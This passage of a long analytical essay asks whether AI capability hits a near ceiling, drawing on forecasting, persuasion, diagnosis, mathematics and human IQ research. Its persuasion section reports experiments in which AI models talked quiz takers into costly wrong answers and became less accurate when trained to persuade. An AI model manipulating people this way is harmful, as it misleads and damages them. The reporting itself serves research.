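AI companies have so far paid for the growth in computing power. But if Anthropic's spending of about $40 billion a year grew another hundredfold, it would reach $4 trillion, roughly the annual output of Japan's economy. At the current pace, that would take less than four years. If spending levelled off while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold. On a logarithmic curve, progress would then slow by 38%, even though the ceiling had not changed.

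## How close are human experts to the limit?

In chess, computers overtook the best humans and kept improving. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think few important tasks are like that. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that in many areas irreducible error is high and human performance is already "essentially near that limit". If they are right, even a far more intelligent machine could do little better than people in those areas.

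Narayanan and Kapoor argue that computers win at chess because it rewards fast calculation, and that a human paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. Most real-world tasks, they say, don't need such speed. For the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the whole system. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

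The predictions could come true even if the argument behind them is wrong. AI might fail to beat trained forecasters because of poor training, even if there is plenty of headroom. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the predictions are imprecise, since they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, 70% of them happen.) They do not measure the irreducible error in either task.

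### AI against the best forecasters

Superforecasters are people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

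In mid-2025 the best AI models were still clearly behind superforecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They appeared to beat the site's human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that uses only questions about future events. Its report *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

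In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, while ForecastBench's other questions come from data series such as share prices, whose past values a machine can easily look up.

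Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and have answered later questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of each question set but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams, which controlled trials have found do better.

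Another objection is that the forecasters can see the market price, which is itself a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after a correction for multiple tests, none did significantly better. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing an advantage. On the 57 settled market questions that the superforecasters had answered, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, an estimated advantage of 0.017 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's estimated advantage, on different questions, was 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040).

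Metaculus makes a fairer comparison by giving humans and AI bots the same questions at the same time and hiding the human forecasts from the bots. In each tournament, it compares the combined forecast of its professional forecasters (Pros) with that of the best bots. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The table combines the figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the newest ones from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means that the bots did worse than the Pros.

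| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (*p* = 0.935) |

The score is 100 times the average difference between the log probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. At a score of −20, the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%.

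Nine of the ten Pros each beat every individual bot in spring, and four did so in summer. But in August 2026 a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament open to everyone, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close.

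The prediction about forecasting has held so far, since no contest has shown AI meaningfully ahead of a trained team. But the results would look the same if AI were passing the human level on its way up. The bots gained nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but only one point between spring and summer. The slowdown could be the start of a plateau or just chance. With 99 questions, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way, and reducing it to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions.

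### Why a draw does not locate the limit

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 91% chance, and 91 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.082, almost the same as the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The nine surprises might have been pure chance, in which case nobody with the same information could have done better. Or a better forecaster might have predicted all nine and scored close to zero. The forecaster's record would be the same in both cases, and finding a second forecaster with an equal score would not show which is true.

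The disagreements between two forecasters are more informative. If they give probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the Brier score of their average is

average of their two Brier scores − ¼ × mean of (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Two forecasters who both score 0.081 and typically differ by 20 percentage points would score 0.071 if they averaged their forecasts. That is an eighth less error, so neither was at the limit of what their combined information allowed. Two forecasters can both be at that limit only if they agree, although agreeing doesn't prove that they are.

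According to Metaculus, the Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions in spring, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Because the two groups disagreed and logarithmic scoring rewards averaging, a joint team would have scored better than the average of their two scores. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, which suggests that single bots also had room to improve. Adding weak forecasters can make a team worse, because they lower the average score that the team improves on. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

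Markets and crowds were not at the limit either. If the superforecasters' lead over market prices is real, those prices contained avoidable error. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Such bias is reducible, because anyone who knows its direction can correct for it.

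The best evidence for a nearby ceiling comes from sport. In 2010, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets forecast American football games only about 3% more accurately than a simple statistical model, and film takings about 6% more accurately. Even in games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, two betting markets, a forecasting contest and a model that used only past results had typical errors within 4% of one another. When such different methods make errors of nearly the same size, much of the remaining error is probably due to chance.

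In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten replies that leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, while geopolitics has no such rules. In the football data, the best forecasts improved on always guessing 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while the professionals on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, improve on it by 0.13. He also argues that chance plays almost no part in some questions. For example, whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend mainly on facts about AI and economics that a sufficiently clever forecaster could work out today.

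Alexander also uses three analogies to estimate where the ceiling might be. He supposes that the best possible AI would beat top human forecasters by as much as markets beat simple models, as an elite forecasting team called Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters, or as chess engines beat grandmasters. He estimates that when a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that does happen, the AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. If such an AI were well calibrated, its Brier score on questions the market puts at 50% would be 0.23, 0.22 or 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25.

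These estimates put the ceiling above human level, but all three assume that progress in one field resembles progress in another, and Alexander calls parts of the calculation guesswork. He gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. He thinks even the smaller gains are useful, because people who consult a market have usually ruled out 10% and 90% already and want to know whether something is 55% or 75% likely.

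### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is hard to test because researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing tests require too little of participants. In the tests they discuss, people only had to say whether they believed a claim or give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues have run the largest experiments, though these measured opinions rather than actions. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), 24 language models of very different sizes wrote 720 messages about ten American political issues, and 25,982 people took part. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.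 Size made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent and on topic. Even medium-sized models can write a coherent message, so extra size added little persuasiveness.

Their next experiments found ways past the apparent ceiling in that result. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and a larger team tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, measuring opinions on a 100-point scale. Training a model with ten times the computing power moved opinions by about 1.6 points more, so an extra ten points would take roughly two million times as much. Training models specifically to persuade was far more effective, raising their persuasiveness by up to 51%. Better instructions raised it by up to 27%.

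Combining all the most effective methods produced an estimated average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The methods worked mainly by getting models to supply more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate. Persuasiveness had therefore levelled off with model size, while other inputs could still increase it substantially.

None of this compares AI with skilled human persuaders, but an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues did. Among 4,955 people, they found that political messages by GPT-4, a 2023 model, rivalled those of human persuasion experts and beat them on some issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested conversations about the 2024 US presidential election. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards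 her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video advertisements in the two previous elections. But people watch advertisements passively, and a skilled human canvasser might also do better than an advertisement.

The experiment closest to the prediction is reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 1,242 people take part in an online quiz that paid for correct answers. A persuader, either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer each quiz taker towards a right or a wrong answer. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude's success rate was nearly eight percentage points higher overall, and when it argued for wrong answers, it cost quiz takers more money than the human persuaders did.

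So AI can beat people at talking others into choices that leave them worse off, at least when little is at stake. The experiments undermine the idea that human persuaders are generally near the limit, but they don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The human persuaders were paid participants without special training, and the quiz takers chose wrong answers because they believed them to be right. Persuading someone to hand over their savings, or to do something they know is bad for them, may be much harder, and success may depend on trust built over months.

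### Diagnosis

Medical diagnosis also involves uncertainty, yet it turned out to have a lot of headroom. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft researchers compared their AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports figures of 80% and 47% on more typical emergency cases.

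These results show that most of the physicians' errors were avoidable. Physicians were wrong in 64% of the hard cases and the AI in 17%, so at least 47 of those 64 percentage points, or nearly three quarters of the physicians' error, could have been avoided. In the emergency cases, at least 33 of 53 points were avoidable. The AI's remaining errors might be avoidable too, so the room for improvement could be larger than these figures.

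The hard cases were probably a favourable test for a machine. Journals usually publish diagnostic puzzles after someone has solved them, so the necessary information exists and there is less irreducible error than in an ordinary clinic, where some patients recover before anyone learns what was wrong. Remembering thousands of conditions also helps in diagnosing rare diseases. A specialist in the right field might have beaten the generalists easily, but the patient's doctor has to know which specialist to call. The emergency cases matter more because they were more typical and the gap was still large.

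The physicians in the study worked without AI, so the study does not test Narayanan and Kapoor's broader position that AI will not be more capable than people who use AI. Physicians who adopted the system's answers would match its score, but the study does not show whether they could improve on it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess the human can now hardly contribute.

### Mathematics

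Mathematics has no noise at all. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured a pattern behind the distribution of the prime numbers, and for 167 years nobody could prove it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Human mathematicians already had all the information needed for a proof, but they hadn't found one because it was too difficult to find.

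Other results suggest the same thing. In an essay earlier in the year, Noahpinion cited an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years. Terence Tao then used AI to help him understand the solution. Famous problems are a biased sample, however, because people seldom hear about the ones AI tries and fails to solve.

First Proof (2026) avoids that bias by setting the problems in advance. In October it gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems without human help, and 30 experts graded the anonymised answers. The problems were known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, which runs on the same model, solved two more but cost $1,888, about 52 times as much.

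That is a steep fall in returns within a single test, but results still improved between rounds. In the previous round, both entries solved two fewer problems and cost more ($117 for OpenAI's model and $3,200 for ProofCouncil). A score of nine out of ten is also weak evidence of where the ceiling of mathematics lies, since harder problems are easy to find. The experts were less impressed by the writing, and gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average scores for exposition.

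### Noise, feedback and checking

Smith quotes one explanation for the pattern across these fields, from the investor Clifford Sosin. Sosin argues that coding and mathematics are easy for AI because the gaps between known facts are smooth and people can check the answers. In his view, most of what matters emerges from complex systems, where cleverer reasoning produces no new facts. The table separates the properties that this explanation treats as one.

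| Task | Noise | Feedback | Checking an answer | Best AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting world events | Probably high, but unmeasured | Takes days to years, and each event happens once | Impossible until the event, then usually easy | About level with the best teams |
| Persuasion | High for any one person | Quick for opinions, slow for lasting behaviour | Needs large randomised groups | Level or ahead when little is at stake |
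| Diagnosing published cases | Low, since the answer is known | Quick in simulations, slow in clinics | Compare with the confirmed diagnosis | Far ahead of generalists |
| Proving theorems | None | Quick with a proof checker | A computer can check every step | Has solved problems that defeated people for generations |

Noise lowers the ceiling, while slow feedback and difficult checking only slow progress toward it, for humans and AI alike. A field could therefore have plenty of room for improvement and still show little progress because an AI rarely finds out whether it was right. This may partly explain why AI reached expert level later in forecasting than in mathematics competitions, since a model can check thousands of attempted proofs in the time a forecaster waits for one election.

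Noise also makes it hard to tell how much room for improvement remains in forecasting. A single verified proof is enough to show that a machine can prove a theorem, but showing reliably that one forecasting team leads another by a point or two on the Metaculus scale would take well over a thousand questions. People could therefore easily mistake a distant ceiling for a near one, and a superhuman forecaster could go unnoticed for some time.

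The comparison supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since AI has not yet clearly outperformed trained teams where noise is probably highest. But they expected AI to far outperform people at "relatively few" real-world tasks, and diagnosis, which millions of people rely on, already appears to be one. Diagnosis involves judgement under uncertainty and does not depend on superhuman reaction times, so we could not have predicted this from their argument about speed.

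### How to measure a ceiling

The most direct way to measure irreducible error is to look at cases whose recorded details are identical. If 1,000 patients have the same findings and 800 of them have the same disease, nobody with only those findings can do better than 80% on such patients. Large hospital databases might allow this for common conditions. World events don't repeat this exactly, but researchers could build simulated worlds, set the true probabilities, and see how close human and AI forecasters come to them. How well the result applied to real politics would depend on the simulation.

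Another approach is to vary intelligence and information separately. If a forecaster with ten times the computing power does no better on the same evidence, but new evidence helps at once, the obstacle is probably missing information. ForecastBench has run part of this experiment by testing its own basic models with and without the market price. Dominus found that they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Access to the price therefore helped these models far more than their own reasoning did, and on average their reasoning made the price less accurate. Stronger systems might use the same information better, so the experiment needs repeating with them.

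A plateau is better evidence of a nearby ceiling if it persists when the method changes. The persuasiveness of language models seemed to level off with model size, but then rose with different training. Lenski's bacteria kept improving after their fitness curve flattened. If forecasters built in very different ways, with access to the same information, all stopped at the same score for several years and agreed on individual questions, a nearby ceiling would be the most likely explanation.

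Researchers can also look for patterns in a forecaster's errors. If someone can predict when the forecaster will be too confident, using only what the forecaster already knew, those errors are avoidable. A forecaster at the ceiling would show no such pattern. Failing to find one is convincing only to the extent that the search was thorough, but more capable AI would make the search more thorough. The systems that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to stall at human level could therefore help test whether they have stalled there.

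## Do more intelligent people and species gain more power?

An AI that is better than people at diagnosing illnesses or forecasting elections gains power only if it can turn those skills into money, allies or control. The best evidence we have on how readily intelligence brings power comes from people and other animals, because they differ in intelligence and we can see how they have fared.

Grace thinks the evidence makes intelligence look like a modest advantage. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the public. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also notes that many people who became rich and famous through their intelligence are writers and comedians, who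 display it, and that scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions, become rich and famous less often. Money, social standing and allies also help people gain power, and Grace knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh a head start in those.

However, average income is a poor measure of power. A few people hold most of the power in any country, so a trait could strongly affect who ends up in charge even if it has little effect on ordinary salaries.

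### Why are most leaders not geniuses?

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information well were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in cognitive ability, which means an IQ of about 145 or higher. They cite figures from Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched Swedish men's army entrance tests with their later careers.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
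|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the chief executives of large firms, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that extra analytic skill brings diminishing returns in jobs that involve long-range decisions. They doubt that firms are overlooking cleverer candidates, because firms pay so much for the executives they choose.

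One reply is that these averages depend on how each profession selects its members. Medical schools choose students largely by academic results, so doctors would score well on a test even if the last few points didn't help their patients. Boards choose among people who want to run a company and have already managed one, and also look for confidence, contacts and stamina.

Selection on several traits can produce the Swedish figures without any diminishing returns. Suppose boards rank candidates by a score that has a correlation of 0.25 with cognitive ability, and appoint the top one in a thousand. Those appointed average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the boards' score, so their average cognitive ability is 0.25 × 3.37, or 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. This almost exactly matches the figure for large firms, even though each extra point of ability in this model helps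 a candidate as much as the last. The table therefore suggests that cognitive ability has a modest weight in the selection of leaders, but it can't show whether that weight falls as ability rises. Among the chief executives, those who ran larger firms had higher scores.

American leaders may be more exceptional. In *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research and Policy*, Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018) put about half of the US leaders they studied in the top 1% of ability. The figure was lowest for House members, at 20.6%. But they inferred ability from attendance at universities with very high average test scores. Some students at these universities score well below the average, and attending a famous university also provides useful connections. The Swedish scores are better evidence because they come from tests the men themselves took.

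### Do the benefits flatten at the top?

The most direct test is to measure young people's ability and see what happens to them. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) did this in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, using four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Ability explained, on average, between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation in outcomes, depending on the kind of outcome. Allowing for a curved relationship explained only another 0.1%, and they found no level beyond which higher scores stopped helping.

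Their result is strong evidence against the popular idea that IQ stops mattering above about 120. It is weaker evidence about extreme ability, since only about 65 people in a sample of that size would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed the research on a similar threshold for creative achievement and found little consistent support for one. Several of the studies that reported a threshold had small samples.

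Researchers on the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave a university entrance exam to children aged 13 or younger, because tests meant for that age are too easy to distinguish the most able children from other able children. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report on more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, over 25 years later. Of the top quarter of this group, 13.2% had a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter, and 10.5% had an income in the top 5%, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the study, conclude that there is no threshold beyond which greater ability stops making a difference.

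These ratios could arise even if the underlying skill doesn't grow faster and faster with ability. Getting a patent requires passing a threshold, and a small rise in average performance can greatly increase the number of people who pass a high threshold. If performance follows a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations above a group's average, 2.3% of the group will pass it. Raising the group's average by half a standard deviation increases that to 6.7%, almost three times as many.

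Results at even higher levels of ability are less clear. Researchers also followed two groups of children in the top 1 in 10,000 for verbal or mathematical reasoning, 320 in this study and 259 in a similar programme at Duke University. About three decades later, 15% of the first group and 9% of the second had a patent, about the same as in the top quarter of the top 1%. In the same two groups, 7.5% and 4.3% had tenure at a research university. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed people in the top 1% for a decade longer and found that 4.1% had such tenure. The extra ability may therefore have made little difference to patents or tenure. But the groups differed in age and in their mix of talents, and people with a gift for language are unlikely to patent anything.

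The children in these studies also got unusual help. A comment under *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, by Stewart-Williams, relays an objection from the writer Erik Hoel that 95% of one group took up some form of accelerated schooling. The attention that a high score brought them may explain part of their success, so the study probably overstates the effect of ability alone. This bias matters less for comparisons within the top 1%, unless the highest scorers also got the most help.

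### Swedish and Finnish top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seemed to show a clear case of flattening. Among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) said that luck and family background probably play a large part.

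The study compares the ability of men at each income, not the income of men at each level of ability, and luck can flatten the first curve without affecting the second. Suppose each standard deviation of ability adds one unit to a man's earnings score, however clever he already is, and luck supplies the rest. Suppose too that each extra unit of luck is about 2.7 times as rare as the one before. Among men with a very high earnings score *x*, the chance of finding ability *a* is then proportional to

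e^(−*a*²/2) · e^(−(*x* − *a*)), which is proportional to e^(−(*a* − 1)²/2)

This is a bell curve centred one standard deviation above the mean, and it no longer depends on *x*. Average ability among high earners therefore levels off at the Swedish value, even though the return to ability never falls. If extreme luck were more common than assumed here, the very highest earners would score lower than those just below them, as they did in Sweden.

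Finland may not have a plateau. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the Swedish analysis with army test scores and earnings for at least 336,000 Finnish men. The two countries' curves look very similar for the lower 90% of earners, but above that the Finnish one gets steeper. Of the top 1% of earners, 29% had been in the highest of the army's nine test bands. Average earnings also rose slightly faster near the top of the ability range. The Finnish data understate the highest wages, which would tend to hide such a rise. Terviö suggests the countries may differ in how they separate wages from investment income, or in how hard future top earners tried on the test, but calls the discrepancy a mystery.

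These studies give little reason to think that the benefits of intelligence level off within the human range. They also show that most of the variation in people's success has other causes.

### Species, brains and culture

Grace points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and don't obviously have more control over their surroundings. Humans have far more control than either, so power does not rise smoothly with intelligence across species, and most of the gain seems to have come late, in one lineage.

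In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses that lineage as evidence against sharply diminishing returns. Going from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took very roughly two million years, and so did going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each step in intelligence took ten times as much evolution as the last, the second should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he reaches much the same conclusion in a longer analysis.

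One weakness is that years don't measure how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence. Tools and language may have made intelligence more useful, which would have strengthened selection for it and could have kept up the pace even as each step grew harder. The record is also a biased sample, as Yudkowsky discusses, because only a species whose ancestors kept getting cleverer can ask why they did. The record still counts against a steep rise in difficulty between apes and humans, but it doesn't show what happens above the human level.

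Others argue that human power comes mainly from culture. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from the intelligence of everyone who lived between them. Barak and Edelman say that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he came later and had more to build on, not because he was cleverer. They estimate that the scientific revolution increased the world's economic output 10,000-fold, with no improvement in human brains.

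That history shows that power can grow enormously while individual intelligence stays the same. Intelligence still matters, because a species needs a certain amount of it to build up knowledge at all. Chimpanzees that grow up among people are exposed to human culture and still don't learn to build engines. Intelligence and culture seem to multiply each other's effects, so we probably can't say how much of humans' power came from each.

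The cultural view does change what to expect from a single clever agent. Grace argues that someone twice as clever as anyone else does not get technology that is twice as good, only more money to spend on the technology everyone else uses. Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. If everyone's contributions simply added up, a newcomer who did the work of 10,000 average workers would have shortened a three-year project by only about three months.

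Work doesn't always add up like that, though. One good idea can keep thousands of people from pursuing an approach that fails, and Grace thinks it plausible that without certain individuals the project would have needed twice as much labour. She notes that if no person can solve a mathematics problem of a given difficulty, adding more people may not help, so the first AI to beat the best human at mathematics could also beat all of humanity together. An AI could start with much of what human culture has learned, and Grace guesses that it would absorb written knowledge more easily than people do. But it might miss what people learn from practice, and society might not let it own property or hold office.

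### Why did evolution stop here?

*Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* argues that evolution kept raising human intelligence until the returns diminished. But natural selection weighs benefits against costs. Let *b*(*x*) be the benefit of intelligence *x* to an individual's reproduction, and *c*(*x*) its cost. Selection stops favouring higher intelligence when

*b*′(*x*) = *c*′(*x*)

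At that point the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, so the benefit can still be large if the cost is large. Critics of the argument point out that a larger brain has several costs. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The brain also already uses 15–20% of the body's energy, so doubling its consumption would require up to a fifth more food, which could be fatal in a famine. Birth doesn't limit the size of a computer, and a computer can draw as much power as its owners are willing to pay for.

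The benefit in this equation is also narrower than power or knowledge. If an inventor in a band of 100 people thinks of a better fish trap and everyone copies it, the inventor gets about 1% of the benefit but bears all the drawbacks of the larger brain. Evolution may also not have finished. Language, which probably made intelligence much more useful, may be only 50,000 to 150,000 years old, and harmful mutations keep appearing faster than selection can remove them all. So the human level reflects a balance of benefits and drawbacks for one kind of animal, and is weak evidence about where returns would start to diminish for a machine.

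### How much can the human range tell us?

Yudkowsky has argued that human intelligence spans a tiny part of the possible range, with the least intelligent person and Einstein close together and mice far below both. If so, we may learn little about an agent far outside the human range by comparing people.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide compared with the range below it. In one study, the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. Chess programs took about 40 years to improve from a rating of 1300, a modest amateur level, to the world champion's 2800. Grace compares the two ranges in chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart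 and an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone moving at random.

The size of a gap in intelligence depends on how it is measured. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017) uses a measure of brain size adjusted for body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Humans score 5 points above chimpanzees, which score only 2 points above mice, but the ratio between humans and chimpanzees is smaller, at three to one compared with five to one. Years of chess programming don't measure a distance in intelligence either, because they also depend on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on the problem.

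Even a narrow human range would not mean that engineers could cross it quickly. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slowest may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix, while a homemade car that is nearly as fast needs perhaps two centuries of design work to catch up with the fastest. If differences in human intelligence come largely from harmful mutations, the cleverest people may likewise be undamaged examples of the same design. Comparing them with others would show how much repairs help, but not how hard it is to invent a better design or what a better design could do.

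The narrow range of human ability also makes intelligence look less important than it might be across a wider range. If ability has a straight-line relationship with some measure of success, it might account for 10% of the variation in success among people. If the standard deviation of ability were ten times as large, and the line and all other influences stayed the same, ability would account for 92%. An agent 20 human standard deviations above the human average in ability would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the human average in success, a level that fewer than one person in a billion would reach. Grace's modest income figures are compatible with a very large advantage for a much more intelligent agent. But this calculation assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the cleverest person anyone has tested, which studies of human lives can't confirm.

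## When does a small edge bring a large advantage?

A small edge in ability can bring a disproportionately large advantage when every step in a long chain has to succeed, when the same opponents meet many times, when a task rewards only performance above a set level, or when the best performer takes the whole market. Each of these effects depends on conditions that real tasks may not meet.

### Percentage points or halvings?

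Progress can seem to slow or stay steady depending on how people measure it. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* gives a series in which accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. The gains shrink from 25 percentage points to 12.5 to 6.25, but the error rate halves at each step, from 50% down to 6.25%, so progress is steady when measured by the proportion of errors removed.

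Which scale better reflects practical value depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose a warehouse packs 1,000 orders a day and spends $10 correcting each mistake. Halving the error rate from 50% to 25% saves $2,500 a day, the next halving saves $1,250 and the one after that $625, so the savings shrink in proportion to the percentage-point gains. If each decision is instead one step in a plan that fails at the first mistake, then once errors are rare, each halving roughly doubles the length of plan that is likely to succeed.

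Commenters in the LessWrong discussion disagree about which case is more typical. One points out that going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy lets someone plan ten times further ahead with the same chance of being right at the end. Another doubts that people are nearly so accurate, or need to be, since someone who picks up the wrong thing from a desk can put it down and take the right one.

### Long chains of steps

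If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps in a row with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of chain that the agent completes half the time:

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Reliability of each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
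| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

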